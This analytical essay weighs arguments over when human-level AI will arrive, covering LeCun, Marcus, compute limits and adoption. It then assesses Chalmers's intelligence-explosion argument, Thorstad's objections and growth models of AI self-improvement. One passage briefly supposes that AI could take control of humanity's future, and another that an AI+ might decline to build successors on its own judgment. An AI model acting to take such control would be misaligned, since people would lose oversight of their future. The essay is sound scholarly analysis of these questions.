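| LeCun, 2023: errors build up, so long outputs are bound to go wrong | Wrong as a general rule |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: AI's proofs of open problems don't show exceptional ability, partly because some of the problems were merely obscure | The point about obscurity no longer holds |
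| Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Right so far, by any demanding definition |
| Marcus: home robots will be "all demo and very little product" in 2026 | Probably right |
| Marcus: people will remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble | Looks wrong so far |

LeCun argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. The formula is correct if mistakes can't be repaired. But models now routinely write out thousands of tokens of reasoning and correct some of their mistakes along the way, which makes their answers more accurate. In programming and formal mathematics, software also detects errors for them to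 fix.

ARC has had a similar history. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on the puzzles, while an ordinary language model from earlier that year had scored about 5%. Chollet called this a genuine advance, though not AGI, and his organization has since released harder versions. Because o3 is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, whether the result counts against him depends on whether that training is a new method. If it is, Chollet was right that the old method would fail, but the new one arrived within months.

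The hardest evidence for skeptics to explain comes from mathematics. In July 2025, in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduces, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. His reasons included problems with long-term planning and consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He suggested that many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs, but said researchers might overcome them soon. The proof came 16 months later. Optimists got this wrong too. *2025 in AI predictions* records one who gave a 60% chance that a particular line of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025.

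If Litt was right that the same obstacles hold AI back elsewhere, the proof is evidence that AI is overcoming them in general. But a proof checker removes two of the obstacles, since it makes rewards clear and lets a model generate its own training data. Jobs without such a checker may still be as hard for AI as Litt thought.

The predictions in the table come from Marcus's *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, where he also graded his own 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 and counted 16 as correct. Some of the claims, such as that AI agents "didn't turn out to be reliable", leave a lot of room for judgment. In December 2026 he repeated that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

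Critics have long complained that Marcus's examples go out of date while his conclusion stays the same. Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* pointed out that later models quickly fixed most of the flaws he had listed in earlier ones. Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but said the underlying problem remained. He may be right, but if no number of corrected examples would count against his claim, he needs to say what evidence would.

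To his credit, Marcus has made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 (Marcus and Brundage, 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*). One task is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI must be close to this, since it has written 17 million lines of such code for the Riemann hypothesis. Other tasks, such as writing Pulitzer-caliber books or making Nobel-caliber discoveries "with little or no human involvement", look much further off or are hard to judge, so Marcus could still win comfortably.

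Others have changed their minds. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was a decade away. He also called AI agents "slop", but two months later he said they were "rocking the profession" (Wiblin, 2026). In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel had given even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as people by 2032. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030.

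So the strongest remaining version of the argument concerns work that is messy, physical or slow to give feedback. Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have few good ways to measure it. They have put AI in charge of simulated vending machines, and of a real café and shop with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin describes these odd experiments as the best attempts so far. Models still struggle with such work, which is a good reason to doubt that their success in mathematics will soon carry over to every job, but it doesn't show that current methods can't eventually do such work.

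### Limits on power, chips, money and data

Someone who thinks current methods would eventually work can still expect a long wait if companies can't keep increasing the resources they put into them. So far, those resources have grown very fast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means it grows about 3.3-fold each year.

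The most detailed study of how long this can last is still *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2024. They estimated how large a training run each input would allow by 2030 and compared those sizes with GPT-4's training run. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model in 2023.

| Input | Largest training run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
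| Electric power, with training spread over several sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Training data, including images and video | 3,000 to 10 million |

Sevilla and colleagues' central estimate was that the largest feasible training run would be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, with power likely to be the tightest limit. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 10,000-fold growth takes between six and seven years, so the trend could continue until about 2030 before it met the limit. The estimates are two years old and their ranges are wide, but nothing since then shows that a limit came much earlier than expected.

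Money may matter as much as any physical limit. A run of that size would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies will pay only if they expect the resulting model to earn more than that. A few more years of growth at the same rate would take spending into the trillions. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* argues that growth in training compute can't continue beyond this decade, so progress after 2030 would have to come mostly from better algorithms.

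Written text runs out earlier. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that companies would have trained on roughly all public human writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. This limit has turned out to be less restrictive than it sounds, because companies have moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, which uses tasks rather than text. But someone has to build those tasks, and each needs a score. That is easy for programming but hard for running a hospital ward, where people disagree about the score and an attempt takes months. The supply chain that Patel described in December 2025 exists because good practice tasks are scarce.

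Slower growth in inputs delays human-level AI because AI's abilities improve by a similar amount each time effective compute grows tenfold. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times the effective compute that the best models had at the end of 2026, a figure invented for this example because nobody knows the real one. If computing grows 3.3-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Human-level AI would then arrive after six years, at the end of 2032.

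If a shortage of power and money cuts the growth in computing to 1.3-fold a year from the start of 2030, when half of the distance remains, effective compute grows only 3.9-fold a year. The second half then takes about five years, and human-level AI arrives in early 2035. Algorithms may slow down too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the yearly gain from algorithms drops from 3-fold to 1.7-fold, effective compute grows only 2.2-fold a year and the date moves to about September 2038.

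The length of the delay depends on how much more effective compute human-level AI needs. If it needs only a thousand times more, it arrives at the end of 2029 and the shortage makes no difference. The argument from inputs is therefore a reason to expect the chance of arrival in any one year to fall from 2030 onwards, but not to doubt an arrival before then. The resulting timeline has a good deal of probability in the next few years and a long tail. Eli Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder has this shape, with an even chance by 2030 but a 10% chance that it will take until after 2070.

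The main reply is that better algorithms could keep progress going, particularly if AI helps to find them. This is plausible, but the forecast then depends on future discoveries instead of a measured trend.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy over decades, through the same stages as earlier inventions, and that people can stay in control of it. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

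"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms start using the products. Finally, firms reorganize their work around the technology, and laws and professional habits change. Each stage has its own pace. A new model can come out every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it for diagnosis has to test it, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it.

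Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. But most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The argument so far is about AI's effects on society, but Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about capability, which bears on when human-level AI will exist. They argue that in many fields AI can improve only by being used, and that people will allow it to be used only as fast as it proves safe. In their example of self-driving cars, a company puts a few cars on the road, learns from what goes wrong, and only then sends out more. Slow adoption delays the technology itself if most jobs are like driving, but not if AI can learn most jobs from simulations and records.

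Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, don't deny that AI will match people on more and more tasks. They reject the idea that AGI is a single event with immediate consequences, as they explain in a 2025 follow-up essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*. In November 2025 they wrote an article in *Asterisk* with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario describes rapid automation. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI existed, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen soon, so the "normal technology" view can't settle the question of dates alone.

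Patel rejects the argument from slow adoption, even though he used to expect a late arrival. Firms hire new people all the time, despite the cost and the risk of choosing badly. An AI that worked like a capable employee would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes. On this view, if firms aren't using AI for most of their work, it probably can't do that work yet. He has a point about office jobs, but it applies less to medicine or aviation, where regulators also have to approve the use of AI.

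### Evidence from the economy

AI had still not had large effects on GDP and employment when Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026. Slow adoption and gaps in AI's abilities would explain this equally well.

AI may be starting to affect jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios. The gap came from firms not hiring rather than from layoffs. Both organizations cite AI as a possible cause, but interest rates and over-hiring after the pandemic could also explain much of the gap.

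Economists' low forecasts deserve some suspicion as well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu estimated that firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives 0.66%.

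The method is reasonable, but the inputs describe the AI of about 2023. If AI could do half of all tasks at half the cost, the same formula would give 25%. The estimate can't be evidence that AI will stay limited, because that is one of its assumptions.

Revenue growth suggests an earlier arrival. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Few technologies have ever sold so fast. Yet $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so even very rapid growth in AI revenue can barely show up in GDP. That growth may also be unsteady. *Fortune* reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion between the end of September and the end of November.

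Marcus said in December that about 90% of the companies investing in AI had seen no return. If that is right, much of the AI revenue comes from firms that are still experimenting, and some of them may stop. It may also come from firms that are still reorganizing around AI, as factories once did around electricity. Another year or two of renewals would help distinguish the two groups.

Science is a useful test because scientists adopted AI quickly and faced few rules against it. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to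 later ones, such as testing and checking.

This finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's effects more than their view of its adoption. Scientists adopted AI within a few years, far faster than factories adopted electric motors, but an experiment that needs six weeks of cell growth still takes six weeks. The evidence is limited because it relies on scientists' own impressions and describes AI that mostly produces ideas and text. Better robots or simulations could also speed up the testing.

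### What would count against each argument

An AI that learned an unfamiliar job over several months, from the same feedback a new employee gets, would refute Patel's original argument. A robot that could do ordinary chores in a house it had never seen would refute LeCun's, if it were built with today's methods rather than his. If language models were still improving at mathematics in 2029 but had made little progress on either of these abilities, the argument from missing abilities would be much stronger than it is now.

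Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make anyone reconsider a long timeline. The first is AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. This would show that AI no longer lacks long-term planning and consistency, at least in software. The second is AI automating more than half of AI research. This would undermine the assumption that finding a new method will take decades and would make scarce computing power easier to work around.

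The argument from inputs is easier to check because it gives a date for the slowdown in compute growth. If training compute is still growing three- or fourfold a year in 2032, the limits are much looser than Epoch AI estimated. The argument would also fail if compute growth slowed on schedule but AI kept improving at the same rate as before.

The most damaging evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be several years of productivity growth far above anything in the past century, soon after the release of a new model. Their claim that AI has to be adopted in a field before it can learn to do the work well could fail earlier, if AI reached the level of a good professional in a field where hardly anyone had let it work, such as surgery or criminal defense.

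## The argument from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion

People who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive can still agree about what it would lead to. Chalmers gave the standard argument that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence. He wrote the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### The premises and their time limits

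Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

His argument has three premises, each qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters":

1. AI will arrive before long.
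2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. A broader definition that covered anything that might prevent superintelligence would reduce the conclusion to the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Under the narrower definition, a critic who thinks AI design will run into diminishing returns can't call that a defeater and has to reject the third premise.

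Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but he chose the longer periods to make the premises easier to accept. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that human-level AI was far off. In a 2012 reply to commentaries on his paper, Chalmers said that the state of AI at the time might cast doubt on human-level AI arriving within years or decades, but not on it arriving within centuries.

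The second and third premises don't depend on when human-level AI arrives. Both are conditional, so someone who expects it in 2150 can accept them as readily as someone who expects it in 2028. But they do depend on how quickly AI improves after that. If each improvement on human-level AI took a century, machines might still become superintelligent eventually, but there would be no explosion, and both premises would be false as stated.

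The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence is rising anyway. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this rate would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. He thought cultural and economic growth were more powerful, but saw little reason to expect them to produce a change as large as AI++ within centuries.

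### Why there would be human-level AI at all

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain in enough detail to roughly reproduce its behavior. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People will be able to emulate it within centuries, and the emulation would behave much as a person does. Since Chalmers judges intelligence by behavior, the emulation would count as human-level AI.

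The physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use those processes too, since the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require an ordinary computer. A harder objection is that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and can't be copied. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim, though he doesn't consider the matter settled.

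Another commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers responded that, as a rough schedule, he expected people to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without any foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it much faster. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Even if intelligent life evolves on very few planets, everyone who wonders about it lives on one of them, so we can infer little from its evolution here about how difficult it was. Octopuses, which became fairly intelligent on a separate branch of evolution, are some evidence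 that it isn't so difficult. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

Actual progress in AI is now better evidence for the first premise than either argument. Today's systems come from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as another possible route. The emulation argument is still a useful reply to people who think current methods will stall, because it describes a route that doesn't depend on those methods.

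### From human-level AI to AI beyond any person

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children.

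Brain emulation isn't extendible either. Once an emulation behaves exactly like the original brain, making it more accurate won't make it more intelligent. Emulation could still help, because researchers could run emulated scientists on faster hardware, or experiment on them to learn how to design something better. Machine learning is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

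According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks Chalmers confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence, and quotes his remark about improving the learning algorithm as an example. The distinction is important, but the remark is a poor example of the confusion. Chalmers wrote that "we" would improve the algorithm, so people are still doing the work at this step. The AI doesn't have to be good at designing AI until the third premise.

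The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that the second premise only requires extending a method from the human level to somewhat above it. Someone who rejects the premise has to believe either that people are about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at our own level. Chalmers found neither very plausible.

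Experience since 2010 supports him on particular abilities. AI's progress in mathematics, for example, did not stop at the level of an average person. It is less clear whether he is right about abilities that AI learns mainly by copying people, because there is no superhuman work to copy.

### From there to superintelligence

The third premise rests on Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. Chalmers turned this into a proof by induction, which shows that something holds for the first case and that each case leads to the next.

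AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its maker, and δ is the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. The inductive step is that any AI in the series can create another at least δ times as intelligent as itself. Repeating this step enough times leads to superintelligence. If δ is 1.1, so that each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, a 100-fold increase takes 49 generations.

Like Good's version, the induction doesn't establish how quickly each generation follows the last, so Chalmers supports "soon after" with a separate assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Forty-nine generations would take about half a century at one a year, but almost five hundred years at one a decade. At the slower rate, the third premise would be false even if every step of the induction were correct.

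McDermott thought the proof was invalid, because a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions rule this out, since each generation has to improve by at least δ. That makes the proof valid but leaves open whether real machines could keep improving by that much.

### The proportionality thesis

The inductive step depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. It would fail if intelligence had an upper limit not far above ours, or if more intelligent systems weren't better designers. It would also fail if returns diminished so that, in his example, a 10% increase in intelligence led to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

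In that example, the machines would keep improving forever but never become 22% more intelligent than the system that started the series. Intelligence after many generations is the starting level multiplied by 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 and so on, a product that never exceeds about 1.214. Walsh makes the general point that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a limited amount.

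Not all diminishing returns have this effect, as the table shows.

| Gain in each generation | Intelligence after 10 generations (start = 1) | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.59 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time | 1.21 | Never |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, then always 2% | 1.35 | 228 |

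In the third row intelligence has no upper limit, but growth is so slow that this makes no practical difference. In the last row returns diminish at first and then level off, and the machines still become superintelligent. A critic therefore has to show that returns keep falling. Whether they do would be hard to tell early on, because the last three rows look similar after ten generations.

Chalmers points out that proportionality only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. With a 10% gain per generation, that means 49 generations, which is still a lot of consecutive successes to assume.

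He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious problem of this kind, but gives two reasons to expect the thesis to hold. A 10% gain in intelligence could lead to breakthroughs that bring a much larger gain in the next generation. Fairly small differences in people's design ability also seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

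Chalmers also considers the worry that small improvements could lead to a dead end, where every minor change makes the system worse. He replies that designers, unlike evolution, can leap to a quite different design if they can see that it would be better.

Chalmers retells a parody, suggested by a teacher in a Berkeley audience, that shows how much the argument depends on the proportionality thesis. A superteacher is someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, although the reasoning is the same as Good's. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may cause diminishing returns. The comparison isn't exact, because AI designers can replace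 the "brain" itself. But the parody shows that Good's reasoning can't establish an intelligence explosion without evidence that proportionality holds for AI design.

### The argument without "intelligence"

Chalmers replied to people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity by basing the argument on a more specific capacity. His full version uses two, G and H. G is *self-amplifying*, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is a capacity we care about that rises with G. For example, G could be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

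Suppose we have a programming ability of 100 and can build a system with 110. That system is 1.1 times as good as we are, so the best system it can build must be at least 1.1 times as good as the best we can build, or at least 121. The next is at least 133, and G keeps growing this way as long as the assumption holds.

The link between G and H can be much weaker. Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in G always produces some small increase in H. If a 100-fold increase in H took a 1,000-fold increase in G, it would take 73 generations of 10% growth in G instead of 49. H can even be a trait that programmers have no more of than other people. Happiness might be an example, because programming ability might help a system create happy systems even though it probably doesn't make the system itself happy.

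This version avoids disputes about measuring general intelligence, but it needs evidence that the capacities are linked. Chalmers uses the term *correlation obstacle* for the possibility that G rises without much improvement in other capacities. Tadepalli raises a worry of this kind, doubting that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly match experts in other fields. Present systems give this doubt some support, since they are much better at mathematics and coding than at choosing research questions.

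Even if the capacities exist, people or machines may decide not to use them. Chalmers thought this was the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. A government might ban the research, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a more capable successor was against its interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Chalmers doubted that a ban could work indefinitely but left the question open, so his conclusion assumes that nobody chooses to stop.

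### What the commentators missed

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries on his paper endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly and about eleven were sympathetic or leaned that way. Seven rejected it outright, but only three of those dealt with his argument in detail. One was by Selmer Bringsjord, who argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine in a more powerful mathematical class, so AI could never produce superintelligence (AI++). Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class. If people are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, and that class may also include systems far more intelligent than Einstein.

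Others thought AI would lack something essential to human intelligence, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that designers could give AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems. If intelligence is understanding, the argument can be restated in terms of machines with more and more understanding.

None of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, which mildly disappointed him because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. The philosopher David Thorstad took up the thesis in detail twelve years later.

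### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours, and that this growth will transform human history. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect this growth to follow.

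Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Fast growth often levels off, so a period of fast growth is weak evidence that it will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion. He concludes that such an extraordinary claim about AI needs extraordinary evidence.

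That demand is fair, but how much evidence is needed depends on the exact claim. In Bostrom's 2014 model, which Thorstad also criticizes, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and then heads toward infinity. Chalmers only needs growth "within decades", and steady exponential growth could be enough for that. By Thorstad's figures, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. At 2% a year it would take almost 350 years, which is too slow even for Chalmers. So Bostrom's claim needs much more evidence than Chalmers's, though both require growth to continue for a long time.

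Thorstad's next three reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that physical resources are limited. His fifth is that capability rises more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling.

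These results depend partly on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point advantage means tenfold odds of winning. A steady rise in Elo rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh (2016) argues more generally in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on how one measures it. Chalmers accepted that his argument would fail on some scales, such as a logarithmic one, and said the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. No scale is generally accepted, which is a problem for both Thorstad's linear trends and the proportionality thesis.

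Thorstad invited defenders to suggest a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is METR's time horizon, published the following year, which grew about 3.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. But if effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, as seems roughly right, the horizon grew only with the square root of effective compute, so a hundredfold increase in effective compute brought a roughly tenfold increase in the horizon. The measure shows the exponential growth Thorstad asked for, but it also supports his claim that capability rises more slowly than its inputs.

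### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad says that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but less able to design a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't help, because the machines Turing designed could not design anything.

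These criticisms seem right. Turing's example shows that some people design far better things than others, but the thesis is about whether a better designer creates a better *designer*. AI that helps build its successors is much better evidence, and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before may be the first strong example. Thorstad's first objection still applies, however, because the finding comes from one company over a short period and doesn't show whether returns will still be high twenty generations later.

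Bostrom's argument, in his book *Superintelligence*, uses a formula:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does the design work itself, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the AI becomes more intelligent, intelligence grows faster than exponentially and can become infinite in a finite time.

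Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance was that computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, because maintaining the pace of chip improvement took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Intelligence also did not double whenever hardware capacity did. With both corrections, recalcitrance appears to have been rising. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also argues that growth toward infinity is harder to achieve than recent models imply.

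Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, but Thorstad thinks they describe possible improvements without showing that they would lead to superintelligence. For example, an AI might read the entire Library of Congress. That would surely help, but humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight about software might be enough. Thorstad calls this a restatement of the hope behind the hypothesis, because Bostrom gives no evidence that such an insight exists.

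### Whether diminishing returns are enough

The main reply to Thorstad is that improvements can become harder to find and still arrive faster, if the workforce looking for them grows quickly enough. Suppose the next improvement takes twice as much research as the last one, but AI supplies four times as many researchers. If the added researchers are as productive as the original ones, the improvement will take half as long. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI raised this objection in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper. He noted that standard economic models assume ideas get harder to find, yet predict accelerating growth if AI can do most jobs and the proceeds can pay for more AI.

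Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh all five. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. His first answer is reasonable, since a model that allows acceleration doesn't show that the real-world values are high enough to produce it. The second is weaker, because new technology is the main source of long-run economic growth.

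In the comments on an earlier *Summary* by Nicholas Kruus, a reader asked why growth has to continue for long when a few days might be enough for AI to surpass us. The answer was that a short burst would resemble the population boom, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break would come when people were no longer the most intelligent agents and lost control of their future. That could happen well before AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than us, so Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth don't rule it out. But slightly superior intelligence wouldn't be enough to gain control of the world.

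### A very large AI workforce

Another reply doesn't assume that machines will become vastly more intelligent. A second reader of Kruus's summary thought the strongest argument for something like a singularity was that AI could make a year of research much cheaper. There could then be orders of magnitude more research than people can supply, whether or not any single AI is a genius.

Chalmers had said something similar to McDermott in 2012. Even if AI could never be much more intelligent than people, there could be far more of it and it could run far faster. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thought it would be very close to AI++. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw.

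This reply makes the proportionality thesis much less important. A company with enough computing power could run a million copies of a human-level researcher without designing anything more intelligent. The third premise would still be false if none of the copies could build AI++, but the effects on science, industry and military power might be enormous.

However, copies may be less useful than the same number of different people. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, assume that research effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of AI researchers. A reader objected that two copies of a model have the same training and blind spots, and that asking ChatGPT for research ideas five times doesn't give ideas that are five times as good. Kirk-Giannini compared this with copying Ava, an imaginary, very talented researcher. Her copies could retrain and work on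 different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept less talented ones. The reader agreed that a few Avas would help but thought a company made up only of Avas would suffer from groupthink.

Both points seem right for different kinds of work. Thousands of copies could test thousands of changes to a training program at once, and it would hardly matter that they thought alike. They would be much less useful if research was stuck because of a mistake they all shared. AI companies can reduce this problem by using different models, but models trained on similar data may also share blind spots.

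Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a weak form of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak form has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

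Harris, who wrote the 2024 summary, doubts that the economic argument shows AI would be dangerous. AI that could do most people's jobs might make the economy grow very fast, but showing that such AI could overpower everyone would take a further argument. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in that discussion, proposed using "singularity" to mean rapid growth, such as an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade. Tenfold growth in a decade is about 26% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained. People might remain firmly in control throughout such growth.

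## How fast self-improvement could run

A company that could run a million AI researchers would improve its AI faster than it does now. Whether the pace would then keep rising depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Economists have long studied these effects in ordinary research, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion use their equations.

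### The growth equation

Let A stand for how good AI is on some scale. In the standard model,

rate of improvement in A = k × A^r

Here k sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly AI's current ability speeds up further progress. When r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, however good AI already is. When r is 1, A grows exponentially, rising by the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and when r is above 1, each takes less time.

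The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

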